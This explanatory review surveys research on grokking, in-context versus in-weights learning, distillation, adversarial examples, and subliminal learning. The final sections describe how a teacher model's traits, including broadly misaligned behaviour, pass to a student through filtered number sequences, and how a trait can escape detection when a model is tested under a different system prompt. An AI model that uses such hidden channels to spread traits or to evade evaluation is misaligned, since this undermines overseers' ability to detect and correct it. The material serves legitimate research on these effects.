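Manir and Rupa's main claim about depth is weaker than it looks. Two-layer networks grokked in four of five runs, four-layer networks in none, and eight-layer networks in three. They conclude that deeper networks need stabilising features, such as connections that let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. But only the eight-layer networks had these features, and they were also twice as wide as the others. In another experiment in the same study, plain four-layer networks grokked in all five runs with greater width, lighter weight decay and a higher learning rate.

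The four-layer networks that failed never memorised the training pairs, so they weren't stuck between memorising and generalising. Excessive weight decay more likely caused the failure, and Manir and Rupa blame it when they discuss the same settings later in the paper.

Their experiment on weight decay is more convincing. It used wide four-layer networks, with three runs per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay (steps) |
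|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 (memorised only) | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 (failed to memorise) | – |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 (failed to memorise) | – |

Where grokking occurred, the weight decay multiplied by the delay was always between 19 and 25. The delay was therefore roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay, as Liu and colleagues had found four years earlier with a different type of network. The best weight decay was 0.001, but at only twice that value the networks couldn't even learn their training examples.

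The paper's abstract reports that transformers take only 1.11 times as long to grok as simpler networks. A later experiment in the paper, which gave each type its best weight decay, found a ratio of 1.90 instead, with average delays of 50,800 steps for transformers and 26,800 for simpler networks. Even this difference could be due to chance, because the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps over five runs, and the same setting had averaged only 24,000 steps in an earlier set of three runs.

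### When more data slows learning down

Power and colleagues found that more training data shortens the wait for high test accuracy. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes a task where this is true only up to a point. Small transformers received two strings of five letters and filled in a 6 by 6 table of scores, following a standard method for aligning DNA sequences. An answer counted as correct only if every number in the table was right. The networks reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps with a training set of intermediate size, and larger sets slowed them down. In three-digit multiplication, more data helped at first and then made little difference.

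One possible reason is that small samples contain accidental patterns that make a rule easier to find. So and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which each cell in a row switches on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on. One neighbour's state doesn't help to predict the answer if every row is equally likely, but in a small sample it helps slightly by chance. When the researchers unbalanced the training data in this way, the networks generalised sooner on unchanged test data. This is good evidence for the simple task, but it's still a guess that the same thing happens with the DNA tables.

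The study also weakens the idea that a network has to memorise first and generalise later. So and colleagues added four random bits to each correct answer, and a network could learn these bits only by memorising them. With larger training sets, the networks got the whole table of scores right before they had memorised the four bits, so they were learning the rule while much of the memorising was unfinished.

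### Learning from context and learning from weights

In grokking, a network first memorises answers and later learns a general rule. Small transformers trained to label handwritten characters can do the reverse, learning a general method first and later switching to stored answers.

In-context learning uses examples in the input to handle a new case without changing the weights, whereas in-weights learning relies on associations stored in the weights during training. In-context learning attracted attention when GPT-3 turned out to be capable of it, although nobody had designed its training for that purpose. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of the training data produced the ability.

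The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people. Each input contained eight drawings, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth drawing that the network had to label. A character kept the same label throughout training.

The example below is shortened to two labelled drawings. Suppose that in training the character "ka" always has the label 812, "mu" has 45 and "ro" has 310.

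| Purpose | Input | Answer from context | Answer from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ka 812, mu 45, ka ? | 812 | 812 |
| Test of in-context learning | new character A 1, new character B 0, A ? | 1 | none |
| Test of in-weights learning | mu 45, ro 310, ka ? | none | 812 |
| Test of which one dominates | ka 45, mu 812, ka ? | 45 | 812 |

Both methods give the right answer in the training example, so the network can use either, but the tests distinguish between them. For in-context learning, the researchers compared only the logits for labels 0 and 1, so the chance of guessing correctly is 50%. For in-weights learning, it is usually 1 in 1,600. The last test, with swapped labels, comes from later studies.

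### Bursts and rare characters

Two properties of the data were essential. The first was burstiness, meaning that a character appears several times close together, as a name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the character to be labelled and one other character each appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could not find the answer by choosing the most frequent label. As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the network became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning.

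The second property was a large number of characters, each of which appeared rarely. In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined as Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. Neither property alone was enough to produce in-context learning.

More variety in the drawings also strengthened in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, because the variety made the task harder, but it apparently hampered memorisation even more.

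In these experiments the network ended up with one ability or the other, whereas large language models have both. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the character ranked x is proportional to

1 / x^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the most common one makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. At α = 1, the network memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1. The researchers point out that the best value of α could change with the training set-up, so this match may be partly a coincidence.

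The type of network also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data. They tried many settings and matched the networks to the transformer in size, but none of the recurrent networks did better than chance at in-context learning.

Training did encourage this ability to some extent, because a bursty sequence rewards in-context learning as much as memorising. It is still surprising that the network learned to use the context, since the fixed labels would have let it memorise everything. The experiment also shows how a language model could acquire the ability without anyone intending it, since ordinary text is bursty and full of rare words.

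### A sudden arrival

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the effects of bursts, rare classes and Zipf distributions in a much smaller network, with two attention layers followed by a small classifier. Its inputs were lists of random numbers instead of drawings. These simplifications made it easier to see how in-context learning begins.

The ability appeared in two stages. The context contained eight of the 32 possible labels. The network first learned slowly to choose one of those eight, which raises the accuracy of a guess from 3% to 12.5%. Then its accuracy suddenly jumped to nearly 100%. The training curves looked much the same for all six random seeds.

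When the jump happened, the attention heads formed an induction head. The first layer attaches to each label a record of the item just before it. The second layer finds the label whose record matches the item to be labelled, and copies that label. Neither step is much use without the other, which helps explain why the improvement is so abrupt.

Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers, and the jump still occurred. One of these numbers controls how much attention goes to labels in general, a pattern the full network develops during the slow stage. Fixing this number at zero didn't prevent the jump, so that pattern can't be the trigger.

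For these detailed measurements, Reddy included many training sequences with newly invented classes, which a network can solve only by using the context. The measurements therefore show how the ability forms when it is necessary for the training task, but not how often it forms when it is optional.

### Losing the ability again

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps on the kind of data that had most strongly favoured in-context learning. The ability peaked and then gradually disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

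Some fading had already appeared in the earlier study when part of the training data was not bursty, which was easy to understand because the context in such sequences doesn't contain the answer. In the new experiment the context always contained the answer, so the network stopped using a method that still worked.

Deeper networks lost the ability too. More characters slowed the decline, and a Zipf distribution with α = 1 delayed it, but with α = 2 the ability never appeared. The same rise and fall occurred when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the lists of numbers that represent words inside LLaMA, a family of language models. They ran each experiment with only two seeds, but the pattern held across a wide range of settings.

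Weight decay seemed to keep the ability from disappearing, at least for the length of the training runs, but with too much weight decay the ability still faded. In grokking, by contrast, weight decay makes the general solution arrive sooner.

### Why a network would drop a method that works

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer an explanation based on rare examples. In their model, a network uses whichever method has the lower expected error for the case at hand. If there are C possible labels and the network has seen a character N times, the extra loss from relying on its weights is roughly

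((C − 1) / 2) × (log N / N)

With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after ten examples and 0.03 after a thousand. The error from using the context doesn't shrink this way, because irrelevant examples in the context always add some error. Using the context is therefore more accurate for a character that the network has rarely seen. With enough training, every character becomes familiar, and using the weights becomes more accurate.

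This explains why in-context learning fades when stored answers are eventually more accurate. But in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, both in-context learning and stored answers could in principle be perfectly accurate. Chan and colleagues found similar cases in which in-context learning persisted, and concluded that the full explanation must be more complicated.

Singh's group suggested in 2023 that the two methods were not quite equal in practice. To use the context, the network has to match two different drawings of the same character, which never match exactly. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested this by putting an exact copy of the drawing in the context. In-context learning then lasted to the end of training in a small two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of decline in the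 12-layer design from 2023, but that result is less conclusive because fading takes much longer in that network.

The 2025 study also revised the account of what replaces in-context learning. The two-layer network never became good at pure in-weights learning. It did barely better than chance on the table's third example, where 812 doesn't appear in the input. But when 812 appeared next to the wrong character, as in "mu 812, ro 45, ka ?", the network was right 98.7% of the time by the end of training, compared with 50% for guessing. It used the context to narrow down the possible labels and its weights to choose among them.

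This hybrid shares part of its mechanism with in-context learning. Singh and colleagues took copies of the network saved at different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. Except for those saved at the very beginning, the copies behaved almost exactly as before. The second layer's function had therefore hardly changed after that early stage, so the switch from one method to the other must have happened in the first layer.

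They also trained the network on sequences with reshuffled labels, a task that only in-context learning can solve. The network struggled to learn this from scratch, but learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed. In their set-up, in-context learning therefore emerged more easily when other methods were also available, because the slowly developing hybrid supplied half of what it needed.

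This last finding may not hold in general. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained larger transformers on reshuffled labels, with four examples of each character instead of one. All four designs reached nearly 100% accuracy within a million steps. The two-layer network that performed poorly might have needed longer training, more examples or more layers.

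Kapl and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with fixed labels, using four seeds, and saw the same rise and gradual decline. Two other designs kept more of their in-context learning than a standard 12-layer transformer did, but were worse at in-weights learning. One ran the same four layers three times, and the other started with four layers and grew to 12 during training by copying some of them.

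The growing network ended up with about the same balance of abilities as an ordinary four-layer network, so perhaps the shallow start was what mattered. This would conflict with the 2023 study, which found no consistent effect of depth but used only half as many seeds.

### What controlled training can't tell us

These experiments give much stronger evidence about causes than the case reports did. Fixing the weight norm almost eliminated the delay, and replacing one drawing with an exact copy stopped an ability from fading, so it's hard to argue that something else was responsible. But each result establishes a cause only for the set-up tested. The molecule network showed a delay without any weight decay, so the same kind of delay can have more than one cause.

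The experiments provide very little evidence of how often these effects occur in ordinary training, because the researchers chose conditions that would make the effects large. An estimate based on published runs would probably make grokking look more common than it is.

Ordinary training practice could also hide both effects. Developers often stop training when performance on unseen examples stops improving, which would have been about 999,000 steps too early in the division experiment. They also won't notice a lost ability unless they test for it separately. Chan and colleagues had no reason to suspect that their most bursty runs would lose in-context learning, since there was no sign of the loss at 500,000 steps.

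Even within one set-up, a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the odds. Four out of five runs grokked with Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99% (95% confidence interval). Finding out how common these surprises are would require researchers to take a representative sample of ordinary training runs, continue them well past their normal stopping point, and keep testing for abilities that the training loss doesn't reveal.

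## Data experiments: learning a task from examples that seem not to contain it

A network can sometimes learn a task from training examples that don't seem to contain it. Researchers have shown this by leaving out all images of one digit, by giving every image a label that looks wrong, or by replacing the images with random noise. In each experiment, a network that had already learned the task helped make the examples. The puzzle is what form the information took as it passed from that network to the new one.

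### The missing digit

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a small network that performs nearly as well as a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tested it on MNIST. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

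Those probabilities contain more information than the labels do. For one image of a 2, a teacher might give "3" a probability of one in a million and "7" a probability of one in a billion. For another 2, it might be the other way round. The student can learn from this which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But such small numbers hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

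pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. At T = 20, the setting that gave 74 errors, "3" gets about half the probability of "2" for the first image and "7" gets just over a third, and differences of that size are easy to learn.

The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student, although the teacher had trained on all ten digits. The student made 206 errors on the test set, including 133 on its 1,010 threes. It therefore recognised 87% of the threes without having trained on any images of them.

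Most of the errors on threes occurred because the student's bias for "3", a constant added to that digit's logit, was much too low. This was presumably because "3" was almost never the most likely answer in its training. The researchers raised the bias by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "3" against any other digit by about 33.

| | Errors on 3s | Errors on other digits | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
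| Before the correction | 133 | 73 | 206 |
| After the correction | 14 | 95 | 109 |

The student now got 98.6% of the threes right but made 22 more errors on other digits. The 98.6% is slightly inflated because Hinton and colleagues chose the value 3.5 to give the best result on the test set, but the 87% doesn't depend on that choice.

They also trained a student on only 7s and 8s, then tested it on all ten digits. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but only 13.2% after they lowered its biases for "7" and "8" by 7.6.

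The training images contained no 3s, but the student could learn about 3s from the teacher's outputs. The teacher supplied ten numbers for each image, and one of them measured how much that image resembled a 3. A student trained on 7s and 8s with plain labels would have had no way to find out what a 3 looks like.

### Changes that people can't see

In the next experiment, the images contain the information, but people can't see it. The experiment builds on a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in several kinds of classifier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could alter an image so slightly that it looked the same to people, yet the classifier changed its answer. They called these altered images adversarial examples. For every network they studied, they made one from every image they tried.

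One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and misclassified only 1.64% of the test images. Pixel changes of typically 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image in the training set. Random changes of 0.1 caused no errors, so the size of the change matters much less than its direction.

Images altered to fool one network can also fool others. When Szegedy and colleagues altered images to fool a network with 200 units per layer, the images also fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time. Images altered to fool the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time. Some altered images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. This makes it hard to attribute the mistakes to the quirks of one set of weights, and it suggests that the networks had learned something in common.

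Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that what the networks share is a reliance on real patterns in the data, which predict the label but which people can't see. Their definition is simplest with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that for some positive ρ

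E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over all images. It is robust if it stays useful even after the most damaging small change δ to each image, so that for some positive γ

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is 0.01 above average in pictures of cats and 0.01 below average in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.2. A single number identifies the animal correctly only 52% of the time, but the sum of all 3,072 does so 99.7% of the time. Adding 0.02 to every number in a picture of a dog would make no noticeable difference to a person, but the sum would then be typical of a cat.

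### Training on labels that look wrong

To test their idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then they labelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled a whole training set in this way and trained a new network on it. To a person, the pictures would look normal and the labels wrong. They then tested the new network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

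In one version, they chose each picture's wrong label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
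| Unaltered images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row, for the fixed rule, has the lowest scores but is the most surprising. With random labels, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its label. With the fixed rule, a picture of a dog is always labelled "cat", so a network that relied on visible content would misclassify every normal picture of a dog. The new network must have learned mainly from the invisible changes, and on CIFAR-10 it still scored more than four times as high as guessing.

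The researchers also ran roughly the reverse experiment. They started from a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples and built a set of images that kept mainly the features that classifier used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant. So vulnerability to adversarial examples depends at least partly on the data, not only on the training method.

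This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed-rule labels. The designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. The theory predicts this pattern, though five designs is a small sample.

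If the theory is right, the results are surprising partly because people can't see the features the networks learn. Training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not a person could see it. The networks that identified patients' race from chest X-rays had likewise found information that radiologists couldn't.

### Features or bugs

The journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, and they narrow down what the experiment proves.

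The alterations may have added faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. That is substantial, but it leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. Such traces also don't explain the fixed-rule version well, because the visible content there is much stronger than any trace and points to the wrong answer.

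*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a more basic problem by getting a similar result without altering any images. A network trained on completely mislabelled data still worked on normal test images. Wallace sees the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors, and so as close to distillation. If a classifier mistakes one dog for a cat and another for a horse, its mistakes contain information about how it tells animals apart, and a new network can learn from thousands of them. So the new network's success in the original experiment doesn't by itself prove that the altered images contain natural features.

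In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. These examples exploit flaws in one classifier, not patterns in the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but not that these features are the only cause of vulnerability.

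The explanation based on features is still influential. *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on training networks to resist adversarial examples, attributes the weakness mainly to non-robust features. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. This description seems better, because the 2019 experiments had already produced both kinds. How common each kind is remains a separate question, as does the role of superposition, which concerns how a network stores its features. Deployed AI systems still have the weakness.

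### Digits learned from noise

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait or skill from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in language models in *Subliminal Learning* and also produced a version with MNIST digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

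Their network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs are the usual digit logits. The other three are auxiliary outputs, which don't stand for anything. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Choose random starting weights and give the same ones to the teacher and the student.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits, using only its ten digit logits.
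3. Make 60,000 images in which every pixel is random. Train the student on these to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs (strictly, the three probabilities that softmax makes from them).
4. Test the student's digit logits on real digits.

The student never received a picture of a digit, a label, or any of the teacher's digit logits. Yet across 100 runs it classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly. Individual runs scored between 26.3% and 76.0%, all above the 11.35% that always answering "1" would score.

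The auxiliary outputs are related to the digit task because the network computes them from the same hidden units as the digit logits. When the teacher learns to recognise digits, its hidden layers change, and so do its auxiliary outputs, even though nobody trained them. The student has to change its own hidden layers to match those outputs.

Training never changes the weights that connect the student's hidden units to its digit logits, because those weights have no effect on the auxiliary outputs. They keep their random starting values. The hidden layers therefore have to change so that these random weights turn the hidden units' values into the right digit.

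Another group confirmed this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), using a different network with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs. The student scored 75.2% when all its weights were free to change. It still scored 73.1% when the researchers fixed both sets of output weights at their starting values and trained only the hidden layer. When they trained only the auxiliary output weights, it scored 8.4%, the same as before training.

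The student had to start from the same random weights as its teacher. With a teacher that started from different weights, it scored only 9.5%. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, networks of several designs could learn from the altered photographs, so the information in them was not tied to particular starting weights.

### Why a shared start matters

A short calculation shows why the student should at least begin by moving in the right direction. It treats all the weights of the network (270,093 of them, counting constants) as one long vector. The teacher and student both start at θ, and training moves the teacher to θ + d. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each auxiliary output changes per unit change in each weight, measured at the shared start. If d is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs now differ from the student's by about

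Jd

Suppose that the student's loss is half the squared length of this difference. Its gradient is then −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the student's first step is

ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's movement, take its inner product with d. Leaving out η, the result is

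dᵀJᵀJd = (Jd)ᵀ(Jd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

This is a sum of squares, so it's never negative. The student's first step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs unchanged.

For example, a network might have only two weights and one auxiliary output, with J = (1, −1), so the output rises with the first weight and falls with the second. If the teacher moved by d = (2, 1), its output is higher than the student's by 2 − 1 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the inner product of this step with d is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is positive, so the student moves somewhat towards the teacher overall.

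Suppose the teacher started from different weights. Its output might be 1 lower than the student's for that reason alone. The student then moves by (−0.1, 0.1), and the inner product with d is −0.1. The difference between the outputs no longer comes only from what the teacher learned, so matching them can just as easily move the student against d.

Moving towards the teacher helps with digits because the teacher moved in a direction that made it better at digits. This follows exactly if the teacher took a single step of gradient descent, because d then points directly against the gradient of the digit loss. Any sufficiently small step with a positive component along d therefore lowers the student's digit loss too.

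### Where the argument stops

In the experiment, the teacher takes about 245 steps and the student about 295. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the result as local, valid near the shared start. After its first step, the student has different weights and a different Jacobian, so the calculation no longer guarantees anything. The student can keep matching the auxiliary outputs more closely while moving in directions unrelated to digits. Training the teacher for longer initially makes its signal clearer, but also takes it further from the region where the approximation holds.

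The auxiliary outputs also don't capture everything the teacher learned. Three outputs on 60,000 noise images give the Jacobian at most 180,000 rows, fewer than the 270,093 weights. So some changes to the weights must leave those outputs unchanged, to first order.

To check whether the student kept moving in a useful direction, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient it followed at each step with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, so the student learned through a long series of small improvements. The average cosine of the angle between the gradients was 0.0075, where 0 would mean they were at right angles.

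Kitkana and Arora then removed from each step the part that would have lowered the digit loss. The student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that those parts of the steps cause the learning. However, the researchers left steps that raised the digit loss unchanged, so the loss rose markedly. Removing the harmful part of those steps too would have been a fairer test.

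They also tried liminal training, a method that had suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. It penalises the student for moving away from its original outputs, then relaxes the penalty later in training. In the digit network, it reduced average accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Removing the part of each training step that helped the student learn the skill worked much better, but that requires knowing in advance which skill to block and having labelled examples of it.

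### What the kernel account adds

Li and colleagues look at outputs instead of weights. They ask how one training step on a noise image changes the student's logits for a picture of a digit. If the teacher and the student each take one step from the same start, the change in the digit logits is proportional to

W K VᵀV Kᵀ Wᵀ (−g)

W contains the weights from the hidden units to the digit logits, and V the weights from the hidden units to the auxiliary outputs. The kernel K measures how strongly a step on the noise image affects the hidden units' response to the digit. The vector −g is the direction of change in the logits that lowers the digit loss fastest. The matrices in front of it multiply to MMᵀ, where M = WKVᵀ, so the change in the logits never has a negative component along −g, for the same reason as before.

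The formula also suggests why the number of auxiliary outputs matters. The rank of VᵀV (roughly, how many independent directions it lets through) can't exceed that number. With one auxiliary output, the student can learn about only one combination of its hundred hidden units. The student's accuracy rose sharply as Li and colleagues added auxiliary outputs, then levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Even without this limit, the student reached only about 83%, compared with 96.4% for its teacher.

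K matters too, because if it is close to zero, training on the noise image doesn't help with digits. Li and colleagues argue that noise works well because it stimulates all the hidden units in many different ways, whereas structured images stimulate only a few. In their tests, random noise gave the best results, real digits worked less well, and shuffled-pixel digits and a single repeated image did worse still or failed.

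Oddly, real digits are worse than noise for learning about digits, and the explanation isn't fully convincing. In a network with one hidden layer, for any hidden unit active on both images, K is the dot product of the two images plus one. K is usually large for two digits because their strokes overlap in the middle of the picture. Variety across the whole set of images may matter more than K for any single pair, though it's not obvious that this explains the result for shuffled digits.

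For realistic training with many steps, the account needs another assumption. Every step keeps the useful part of the change but adds two other terms, one from the drift of the weights and one from the teacher's other training images. Li and colleagues expect these terms to average out over time. Their measurements fit that expectation, but they haven't proved it.

### From digits to favourite animals

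In the language-model version, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in Nature in 2026, reports that more worrying traits, including broadly misaligned behaviour, can spread in the same way. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested, such as favourite animals and trees, simplistic.

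*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) investigated the mechanism, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it that it loved cats, then had it continue thousands of number sequences. They filtered out anything that might refer to cats and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, without the system prompt.

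When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "cat" 2.0% of the time. The trained copies answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average across six runs, though the runs varied widely. There was no similar increase when the student and teacher were Qwen models of different sizes, or when they came from different model families. This looks much like the digit experiment, where the student also had to start from the same weights as the teacher.

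### A single direction

Blank and colleagues found a quite different explanation from the one for digits. It involves a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector by subtracting its average internal activity with a neutral prompt from its average activity with the cat prompt. For the student, they subtracted the original model's activity from the trained student's. As training went on, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

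Blank and colleagues then removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote its numbers. The student acquired almost none of the liking for cats, even though the teacher still had its cat prompt. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the student acquired the liking. They also undid the change along the student's own vector after training, which removed more than half of the effect. As they acknowledge, the vector explains most of the effect but not all of it.

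Numbers can transmit a liking for cats because the vector has more than one effect. It makes the model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes mentions of cats but not the changes in the numbers. The student learns to reproduce those changes by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats. One measurement supports this directly, since adding the vector to the original model made it better at predicting the teacher's numbers, closing about a third of the gap between the model without the cat prompt and the model with it.

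The account also predicts which traits will spread. Across 16 animals, the students tended to acquire the preferences that the steering vector could produce directly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. Students also learned random vectors, and became better at predicting the altered numbers without acquiring any recognisable trait.

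Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment, and their student answered "cat" 91.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original model. They found a parallel to the digit network's auxiliary outputs when they had a student match the teacher on only a few of the 3,584 numbers in its final hidden layer. A student that had to match two to five of these numbers still answered "cat" 50% to 63% of the time, while one that had to match a single number did so about 6% of the time.

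### The same effect, a different cause

Blank and colleagues found two conditions that their language models needed and the digit network didn't.

The first concerns how many weights training can change. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to train a large model. It leaves each original matrix of weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, a correction of rank r = 8 has about 57,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the full matrix. When the researchers instead trained all the weights in Qwen, Llama and OLMo, the students acquired no preference beyond the original model's.

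The other condition is an adaptive optimiser, a training method such as Adam that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent, the preference didn't transfer, even when the student predicted the teacher's numbers equally well. Blank and colleagues traced this to a small share of weights with very large gradients, which overwhelm the weak signal from the steering vector. Adam takes smaller steps for those weights. Students could still acquire the preference when the researchers froze those weights completely, so transfer didn't require updating them, only keeping their gradients from dominating training.

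In the digit network, by contrast, subliminal learning works when plain gradient descent updates all the student's weights. Blank and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector could explain the effect. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activity is the same as changing the layer's biases, so they trained only the student's biases. The student's accuracy stayed close to 10%.

| | Digit network | Language models tested by Blank and colleagues |
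|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | Skill transfers | Preference doesn't transfer |
| Plain gradient descent | Skill transfers | Preference doesn't transfer |
| A fixed shift in internal activity | Not enough | Reproduces much of the effect |

The effect also occurs in language models, but the explanation doesn't carry over. The calculation with JᵀJd assumes plain gradient descent on all the weights, and the language models trained that way failed to pick up the preference. This doesn't contradict the calculation, since an inner product can be positive but too small to matter. Something else must determine whether the effect is large enough to notice.

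The difference probably arises because the student can learn a liking for cats as a single shift that is the same for every question. To recognise digits, its hidden units have to respond differently to a 3 and an 8.

The pattern in the table has one partial exception. When Blank and colleagues replaced the teacher's system prompt with a strong steering vector for a style, such as talking like a pirate, the student acquired some of that style even when they trained all its weights. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with LoRA. So training all the weights may weaken the transfer of a vector without preventing it, and a liking for cats may be too weak to transfer this way.

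### How firm the conditions are

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect disappears when training can change all the weights. With LoRA, the effect first grows and then shrinks as the rank increases. In the test with a preference for wolves, the student named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, so a researcher who tries only one rank could easily conclude that a preference doesn't transfer.

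The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student chose the wolf 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. Someone testing a model with a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait.

The two groups disagree about optimisers. Blank and colleagues report that Nief and colleagues got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the training settings. Blank and colleagues tried the same set-up and couldn't reproduce the effect.

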